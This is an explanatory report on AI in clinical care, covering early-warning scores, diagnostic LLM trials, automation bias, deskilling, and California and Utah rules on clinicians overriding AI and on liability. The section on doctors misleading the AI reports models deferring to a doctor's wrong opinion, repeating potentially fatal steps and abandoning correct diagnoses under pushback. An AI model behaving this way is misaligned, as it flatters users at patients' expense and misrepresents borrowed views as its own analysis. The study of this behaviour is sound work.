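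In the other 439 calls, the score was already high enough to require a review, and 82% of these calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The score had correctly signalled danger, but staff had either not acted on it or not done enough. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review, points out that the benefit of detecting a decline depends on how staff respond.

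Worried families have not overwhelmed the review teams so far. Hospitals received 1,180 calls in March 2026, or between five and six per reporting site, in a country with about 1.5 million admissions a month. Martha's mother, Merope Mills, told NHS England (2026) that the process "is not being overused". Staff made only 156 of the 1,180 calls, fewer than one per site. Nurses may seldom need the helpline because the doctors they work with usually come when called, or they may be reluctant to bypass a colleague.

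## Doctors working with AI that diagnoses

CONCERN turns nurses' behaviour into a warning and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read a patient's notes and propose a diagnosis, and they may be more accurate than the doctor who consults them. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that 81% of the nearly 1,700 doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey said they used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023.

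### Written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose the most likely and suggested what to do next. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

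Doctors' typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though GPT-4 scored 92% working alone.

Some of the gap may come from prompting, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before the trial, while the doctors improvised theirs. The marking also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which GPT-4 can write in seconds but a hurried doctor may cut short. Doctors in the later trial by Everett's group gained more from a customised version of GPT-4 but still scored below the AI alone.

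OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-4 since these trials. Lopez and colleagues tested GPT-5 among other models, and newer ones have followed. The AI's lead on written cases has probably grown.

A written case is easier to diagnose than a patient because someone has already decided which facts matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. An AI can also score well by recommending more tests, much as PERC finds more clots than doctors do. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that the tests and referrals AI models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors recommended.

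### Getting the facts from a patient

In a 2026 paper in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two colleagues concluded that for the cognitive work of medicine, care by AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". Robert Wachter, a doctor who writes about AI, agreed that AI will often do better when given the right facts, but doubted that patients would supply them. He cited an Oxford study in which members of the public using AI did much worse at diagnosis than the same AI given a written case.

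*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler. They point out that the people in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. They also cite a study of Google's AMIE system in which expert doctors approved of how the AI drew out the main complaint in 97% of consultations, and of how doctors did so in 50%. The patients in that study were actors who typed their answers, though, and most doctors are not used to taking a history by text.

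Their best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to an online urgent care service. K Health's AI system first questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment. A doctor then saw the patient, with the AI's recommendations available, and made the decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendation as better in about 21% of visits, the doctor's as better in 11%, and the two as equal in the rest.

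These results favour the AI, but the researchers could not tell whether the doctors had read its recommendations before deciding. The patients had common complaints suited to an online visit, and the reviewers judged the recommendations without knowing how the patients would have done under each. The study shows that an AI can get enough information from real patients to give good advice on routine problems, but it provides much less evidence about how an AI would do with a confused man in an emergency department.

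### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

The largest tests of a general AI model in ordinary clinics come from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat everything from colds to heart disease after three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. In the first version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background and sends everything written so far to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a field in the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the drugs. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

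| Colour | Meaning | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | Read and acknowledge the advice before going on |

A red alert is a soft stop, since the clinical officer can acknowledge it and change nothing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow one. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and assumed he had a cold. The software advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect without the alert.

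Penda found that the timing and threshold of the alerts mattered a great deal. It first considered sending alerts only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. The team decided that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert. They relaxed the standard for taking a history because the model kept raising red alerts over reasonable questions that a busy clinic had no time to ask. They also chose GPT-4o over slower models because late advice was useless.

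### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half, but did not show them its advice. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about AI Consult, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. The approximate rates in the table are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

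| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

Reviewers found one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits when officers had AI Consult. Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the reviewers saw only what the officers had written, and officers with AI Consult wrote more. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

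In the first month, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, almost as often as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then started coaching them and sending each one their rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate fell to about 20%, and most of the reduction in errors came after this change. Like the emails about antibiotics, the comparison with colleagues seems to have worked while leaving everyone free to disagree.

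It also rewarded agreement whether or not the AI was right. Reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the officer left a red treatment alert unresolved, compared with 34% where the last result was green. Red alerts were therefore informative, but in nearly a third of the unresolved cases reviewers thought the treatment was acceptable. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

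Patients did not report a clear benefit. About 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about four in ten answered the follow-up call. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of care. Those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the medicine they came for.

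Penda and outside researchers then ran a larger study of how AI Consult, again using GPT-4o, affected patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

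The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but a small one remains possible because about 98% of patients did well in either group and even a much better diagnosis rarely changes how a cold turns out. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The officers' notes improved, and the tool cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

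The officers were also freer to ignore the advice in this trial, because Penda added no incentives to follow it. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officer's decision justified in only 28% of cases.

At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following some or all of the advice, because officers refused it outright only 232 times. The 72% figure is therefore not the share of overrides that were wrong. The main problem was apparently that officers followed the advice only in part, for example by ordering one of two recommended tests. The reviewers worked from the records, which may not show that a patient could not afford the second test. Still, most officers would probably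 have done better to follow the red alerts more closely.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Following an AI more closely is dangerous when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors advice with planted errors.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran one such trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to check its answers. Bihorac (2026) describes one of the six cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and a blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

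Doctors whose advice from GPT-4o was accurate throughout scored 84.9% on average, while those who got planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

A good model would make errors in far fewer than half of all cases. If the harm is proportional to the error rate, a model that is wrong in one case in 20 would cause an average loss of about 1.2 points instead of 11.6. The real loss could be larger, because people check less carefully when a tool is almost always right.

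Studies of older, narrower AI tools found the same weakness. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians judged why patients' breathing was failing. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while predictions from a normal model raised it by about 3. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the biased model had relied on did little to help.

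Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a German experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Less experienced doctors may therefore benefit most from AI advice while also being the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

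Warning doctors about particular answers may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a score for how accurate its answer was likely to be. Three other AI models supplied the scores. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points. The lights would be less useful against mistakes that all the models share, and planted errors do not test for those.

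### When the doctor misleads the AI

A doctor who tells an AI what they suspect can also make its advice worse. Lopez and colleagues found that an expert's opinion made AI models more accurate on average, but a misleading one made them less accurate and led them to repeat dangerous suggestions. They call this "content steering". It is hard to notice because the models, which were told to do their own analysis, presented the doctor's ideas as part of it.

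The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's list in 66% of runs before the models were given the expert's opinion, and in 94% afterwards. For recommended next steps, the share rose from 20% to 54%. Some of this increased agreement is useful, since the expert's list contained the right answer. But a doctor reading the second list would think the AI had reached the same view independently.

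The effect on a doctor's confidence could be large. Suppose the doctor's diagnosis is right 70% of the time. If an AI that has not seen the diagnosis agrees with 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right to 90%. The doctor would see the same reassuring answer from an AI that had seen the diagnosis, but if that AI agrees with 95% of right diagnoses and 75% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to about 75%.

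When the misleading opinion included steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting 11%. Misleading opinions lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 10 points with no reasoning and by 2 to 4 points when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning did not reduce this loss in every family of models. When the simulated doctor argued back over several turns, some models changed their answers easily and others rarely did, and even models that were otherwise resilient could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

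Ideally, an AI should change its diagnosis when the doctor reports a new finding, such as crackling in one lung, but not when the doctor only repeats an opinion. A model that never changed its diagnosis would not be safer, because the doctor may have examined the patient. Penda used GPT-4o, so an officer's mistaken diagnosis in the record could have made its advice worse too, although neither Penda study measured this.

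### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on an AI may become worse without it, even if it improves care while they use it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In an Italian trial that Sánchez cites, software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

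In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using AI software to point out possible adenomas during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were all experienced, and they may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

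Nobody randomised the doctors or the timing, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres were also busier after the software arrived. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also less than before. Since such software normally raises detection, this suggests something besides lost skill had changed. Sánchez, who searched the literature in August 2026, classes the loss of skill as a "signal" from a single study. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it does not show how much skill they lose or whether they regain it.

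Clinicians can also learn from AI. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which an officer's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the alerts, but hardly changed among those who never saw them. The officers who saw the alerts may have become better clinicians, or better at writing notes that didn't trigger them. Penda did not test them with the tool switched off.

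In a Chinese experiment, fourth-year medical students practised with or without AI and were tested a week later without it. Bihorac reports that 24.6% of those who had used an AI that asked about their reasoning but gave no answers diagnosed a difficult case correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for the answer and 9% of those who had practised without AI. The test was a single case, and more than a fifth of the students were missing from the analysis. But if the result holds, the kind of help an AI gives students affects their learning more than whether they use AI at all.

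### Splitting cases between AI and doctor

A hospital can let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor, rather than use both on every case.

| AI's confidence | Patients | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 582 | 540 |
| Medium | 300 | 240 | 234 |
| Low | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 872 | 844 |

Working alone, the AI diagnoses 872 patients correctly and the doctor 844. If the AI handles the high- and medium-confidence patients and the doctor takes the other 100, together they diagnose 892 correctly, and the doctor has far more time for each patient.

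This works only because the doctor is better than the AI at the cases where the AI is uncertain. Those cases may be hard for everyone. If the doctor were right about only 45 of the 100, the split would give 867 correct answers, fewer than the AI alone. A hospital therefore has to compare the doctor and the AI within each group, as Alur's team did for patients with gut bleeding, rather than assume that an uncertain AI should hand over to a person.

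The AI's confidence also has to be accurate. If it were right about only 510 of the 600 patients in the top group, the doctor would do better on them too. If doctors never saw those patients, nobody would find this out, so the hospital should send a random sample of them, perhaps one in 20, to a doctor who has not seen the AI's answer. This would also keep doctors in practice on ordinary cases.

Breast screening provides the strongest real example of doctors working with diagnostic AI. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In one group of the MASAI trial of 105,934 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images. Sánchez gives the results.

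| | Two readers for everyone | Readers assigned by AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have harmed the woman, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. But sensitivity rose without more false alarms, so the software did more than lower the threshold for recalling women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing only the second reader.

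Some systems have no human reader. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, software that screens autonomously for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places such as Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients often do not know that a machine has read their X-ray and have no way to ask for a person to check it. Brown and Yamoah want humans to be able to override every such system. This is reasonable for patients who question a result, but if every X-ray had to wait for a radiologist, many people would get no reading.

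### Whether a human check makes AI safer

A doctor's check can make an AI's diagnoses less accurate, although people often assume it can only make them safer. The check improves accuracy only if the doctor is right more often than wrong when overriding the AI. This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

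Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. The check raises accuracy when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In the German mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the AI's wrong suggestions but gave a wrong rating in 18% of cases where the suggestion was right. At those rates, having them check the AI would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, the AI would have to be wrong more than half the time. The radiologists graded mammograms on a fine scale, so many of these disagreements would not have changed the woman's care, but the same calculation applies to any tool.

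In the trials by Goh's and Everett's groups, doctors with AI also scored lower than the AI alone. When reviewers in the online urgent care study rated one recommendation above the other, they preferred the AI's about twice as often as the doctor's. If the doctors had read the AI's recommendations, then by that measure their changes made the advice worse more often than better. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that more patients will die if doctors are kept in the loop.

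Their conclusion goes too far, because the studies counted errors without weighing how serious they were, and correcting one missed heart attack is worth making many answers about cough medicine worse. In the planted-error trials, doctors caught some of the bad advice, though they missed much of it. No trial has compared survival among seriously ill patients treated with AI alone and with AI plus a doctor.

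Hospitals could also design the doctor's check on the AI to do less damage. Doctors could add a test or send a patient to hospital against the AI's advice, but would need a colleague's agreement to dismiss a danger that the AI has flagged. The NEWS2 rules for nurses who disagree with a score are similar.

### The physician groups' reply

On 29 September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages and that a doctor with six minutes cannot read it. He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it was now malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI.

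The AMA and five other large physician organisations replied the next day, and Littrell reported their statement on 1 October. Without naming anyone, they said that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They wrote that physicians see patients in context, ask questions, exercise judgement and take responsibility for the care they give. They welcomed AI for the new tools it offers but objected to "pitting physicians against technology". *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA had already published a framework in August insisting that doctors remain central to care.

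The groups are right that being well informed about a record is different from being well informed about a patient. Even after reading all thousand pages, an AI can't take into account that the man looks grey unless someone types it in. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, also fairly pointed out that some of the studies behind the *JAMA* paper were simulations. But in their joint statement the groups did not answer Kennedy's point about the six minutes, and they offered no evidence that doctors' judgement improves on the AI's when the two disagree.

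The doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a more careful case for keeping doctors in charge. Both were among Goh's co-authors, so they know how well AI can do without a doctor's help. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that someone must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome. An 85-year-old with a correctly diagnosed cancer may prefer not to have surgery, and a more accurate diagnosis does not settle that choice. This is a good argument for leaving treatment decisions to doctors and patients, but not for letting doctors overrule an AI's diagnosis.

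## Laws on who may override and who is liable

Even when a hospital allows its staff to override an AI system, a nurse may worry about losing her job and a doctor about losing a lawsuit. In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills that dealt with these worries. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed him to sign. The two he vetoed would both have protected health care workers.

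### The nurses' double bind

Suppose an AI system flags a patient for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol calls for two litres of fluid. The nurse knows that the patient's kidneys are failing and thinks the fluid is dangerous. If she withholds it and the patient gets worse, the hospital may discipline her for ignoring the alert. If she gives it and the patient's lungs fill with fluid, the software company may argue that she should have overridden the alert. Nurses such as Adam Hart had already described the risk of discipline, and AB 2575's supporters wanted to remove both risks.

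According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. The California Nurses Association's fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), lists the bill's aims as telling staff when AI tools are in use, letting clinicians override the tools without retaliation, and holding developers and hospitals responsible for harm. National Nurses United (2026) argued that companies should not be able to "scapegoat" a health care worker who had used an AI tool.

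The bill changed considerably as it went through the legislature. CalMatters (2026) publishes the official summaries of the bill's successive versions, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) has the full June text.

| | April | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling staff about AI tools | Written notice to every user, including that they may override | A list of tools, and details of each, for staff who ask | Nothing |
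| Retaliation for overriding a tool or relying on it | Banned | Banned | Banned, with more exceptions |
| Escaping liability because a clinician failed to override | Barred | Barred | Barred, but defendants may show that they took precautions |

The April notice would have told staff that they could override a tool when, in their professional judgement, the standard of care or the law required it. (The standard of care is the level of skill and care the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same circumstances.) A notice would have been an easy way to prevent disputes like the one at UC Davis, where Melissa Beebe believed she had to follow a sepsis protocol that the hospital described as optional. The June version would have let nurses ask how a tool produced its results, what its known limitations were and how its developer had tested it. The final version included neither the notice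 nor the right to ask these questions.

### What AB 2575 would have done

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not punish a direct patient care worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" an AI tool's output. A worker who thought this had happened could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief and fine the employer.

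The word "solely" would have left hospitals ample room to discipline workers on other grounds. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within what their licence allowed and follow the hospital's written policies. If a policy required a nurse to call a doctor whenever she held back fluids, the hospital could have disciplined her for not calling. But the bill excluded any policy that required workers "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the tool. A hospital could therefore have told nurses what to do after an override, but could not have punished them just for making one.

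The bill protected relying on an algorithm as well as overriding it. That is fair to a nurse who follows a plausible alert that turns out to be wrong. It could also have protected some nurses who followed alerts out of laziness, although the hospital could still act against a nurse who had not used her own judgement at all.

The final version covered only AI systems, which it defined as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The June version had been broader and included tools derived from statistical modelling. Under the final definition, a sepsis model trained on past records would clearly count, a paper protocol would not, and a simple points score or a table of drug interactions probably would not. A nurse could therefore have had more protection against an AI alert than against a written protocol that gave the same instruction.

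The liability clause concerned superseding causes, which are later events so important that they free someone from liability for an earlier mistake. Suppose a software company's model recommends a dangerous amount of fluid, a nurse gives it and the patient dies. The company could admit that the advice was bad but escape liability by convincing the court that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause.

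AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from using that argument. They could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the nurse, the nurse's share could have reduced what the developer owed but not eliminated it. The clause would not have applied to malpractice claims against individual clinicians.

It is uncertain how much difference the clause would have made. Courts do not usually excuse one party's negligence because someone else then made a foreseeable mistake, and many experiments on automation bias have made it easy to foresee that clinicians will miss some of an AI's errors. A hospital is also generally liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs. The clause would probably have mattered most in claims against software companies, because it would have settled a point that patients would otherwise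 have to argue in court.

### The objections and the veto

Hospitals said the bill would stop them from correcting bad decisions. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes it as a ban on adverse action against a worker who overrides a tool "even when a patient is harmed". If a nurse kept dismissing sepsis alerts that turned out to be right, the hospital would have a duty to her future patients to retrain her or take her off the ward.

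The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the April version. The bill protected clinical judgement, but doctors who run practices are also employers, and the April version would have required their offices to give the written notices.

Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied that most Californians want "their nurse—not a robot—making the final call", according to National Nurses United. That does not explain what a hospital should do about a nurse who makes bad decisions, but the bill let hospitals discipline anyone who fell below the standard of care, whether or not an AI tool was involved. The hospital association's description is therefore too sweeping for the final version. But a hospital would have had to defend its reasons to the Labor Commissioner,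 and some managers might have avoided that by not disciplining a bad nurse.

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter sent to senators on 18 August, also argues that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. If so, protecting overrides should place little burden on hospitals.

On 28 August, the bill received 18 of the 21 votes it needed to pass the Senate, with 10 senators voting against it and 12 not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The Senate passed it three days later after more amendments, and the Assembly approved the amended bill by 51 to 16.

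Newsom objected in his veto message that the retaliation clause would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. He did not mention the liability clause, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out. The bill's drafters had tried to meet his objection. Under the final text, the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a retaliation decision would not settle a malpractice or licensing case.

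The objection still has some merit. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse for withholding fluids and says her care was incompetent, but she says the real reason was the override. The commissioner could check without medical expertise whether the hospital had suspended other nurses for similar mistakes that did not involve AI. If there were no similar cases, the commissioner would find it hard to judge whether the hospital's reason was genuine without assessing how bad her decision was. The legislature could have dealt with this by having the nursing board advise the commissioner. The objection is also no reason to reject the liability clause, because courts would have applied it.

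The nurses' unions had mixed reactions to the day's decisions. The president of the California Nurses Association told Johnson that the new laws made it "a historic day in California". National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses". Legally, the veto changed neither hospitals' powers nor nurses' existing protections. An existing California law stops AI developers from arguing that their system caused harm autonomously, but they can still try to blame the clinician who failed to stop it.

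### What AB 1979 protects

The California Nurses Association also sponsored AB 1979, on which the Medical Board of California was neutral. Its main clause requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician can still exercise independent professional judgement when an AI tool informs a patient's care. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), they also may not use AI to do either of two things:

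- perform by itself any clinical function that the law reserves for someone with a licence;
- direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing such a function, except for supervised trainees.

In England's NHS 111 system, call handlers without clinical training follow a script. The ban on guiding unlicensed staff could rule out an AI version of this system if California counts that kind of triage as work for a licensed clinician. Neither ban covers paperwork or routine messages that need no professional judgement.

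An earlier, stronger version of the law would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a tool's output (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). In May the hospital association told legislators to vote no unless they amended the bill (Farouk, *Vote NO on AB 1979*, 2026), and the legislators later dropped that requirement. The change matters for lazy compliance, because a nurse who follows an alert without looking at the patient has based her decision solely on the tool. The earlier wording would have made the hospital responsible for preventing this, but the final wording requires only that she be able to use her judgement.

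AB 1979 is also unlikely to help a nurse in Beebe's position much. Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert. She could argue that this rule took away her independent judgement, but the hospital could reply that a licensed clinician, the doctor, still made the decision. If the hospital disciplined her, AB 1979 would give her no specific right to complain. It refers violations by doctors to the state's medical boards, and lets licensing boards seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. It sets no specific penalty for a hospital that pressures nurses to obey a tool.

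On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care. It would have let software score a questionnaire but allowed only a professional to interpret the result. Newsom objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. California has therefore protected clinicians' right to use their own judgement without settling how much of an AI's routine work they must check.

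### Utah's definition of a meaningful review

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has gone further in defining a proper check. On 24 November it published draft legislation for 2027, which it calls "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI.

| Class | What the AI does | Where it may operate |
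|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but does nothing clinical until a licensed clinician decides | Anywhere |
| Directive | Acts before a clinician has reviewed the case, under an approved written protocol | Only under a special agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a special agreement with the state |

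These agreements are temporary and come with regular audits. They can reduce a company's fines or give it time to fix a violation, but they could not waive liability for malpractice.

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed clinician must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five kinds of check:

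- looking at only a sample of outputs;
- looking after the output has reached the patient;
- confirming only that the software ran or that a form is complete;
- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it;
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them.

The last exclusion is the most ambitious, because it accounts for clinicians who have every right to override but no real chance to do so. A doctor who has to approve 300 AI-written prescriptions in an eight-hour shift, for example, has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the doctor can review at most 120 and has to sign the other 180 without meaningful review. Hospitals and regulators would probably argue about how long a proper check takes, and a hospital that took the rule seriously would need more doctors or fewer prescriptions.

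Sampling can still show a hospital how often its AI is wrong. But it doesn't catch errors that affect patients outside the sample, so it makes sense to encourage sampling without letting it replace review.

The draft would also stop hospitals from requiring clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. This would protect them more broadly than AB 2575, which dealt with what happened after they had used one. The ban may go too far, because unless Utah defines "use" narrowly, a nurse could refuse even to look at a tool's warnings. If a trial showed that an early warning system saved lives, a hospital would have good reason to insist that every nurse look at its warnings, even if it let them disagree.

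### Protection for clinicians who follow a wrong output

Under the Utah draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician followed a wrong output, a court would presume that the clinician was not negligent, unless something the system displayed should have alerted the clinician to the error. A patient could defeat this presumption by proving that a reasonable clinician would have caught the mistake. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

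This presumption is fair to a doctor who relies on a model with several hundred inputs and cannot see that one of them is wrong. It puts responsibility on the organisations that chose, configured and monitored the model. But clinicians who override a correct output would get no such presumption. Suppose a doctor thinks an AI's advice is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the patient is harmed, the court would presume that the doctor acted properly if the doctor had followed the advice, but not if the doctor had overridden it. The draft could therefore encourage clinicians to follow advice they doubt.

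A matching presumption would reduce this imbalance by protecting clinicians who override an AI after examining the patient and recording a reason. It would also protect some clinicians who acted on bad hunches, so patients would need to be able to rebut it in the same way.

Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its decisions would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. This would include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or switch off the system. A patient could recover the full damages from any one of them. A hospital that adjusts the settings might therefore have to pay all the damages for an error that was mostly the developer's, and would then have to recover the developer's share itself.

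### Utah's prescription trial

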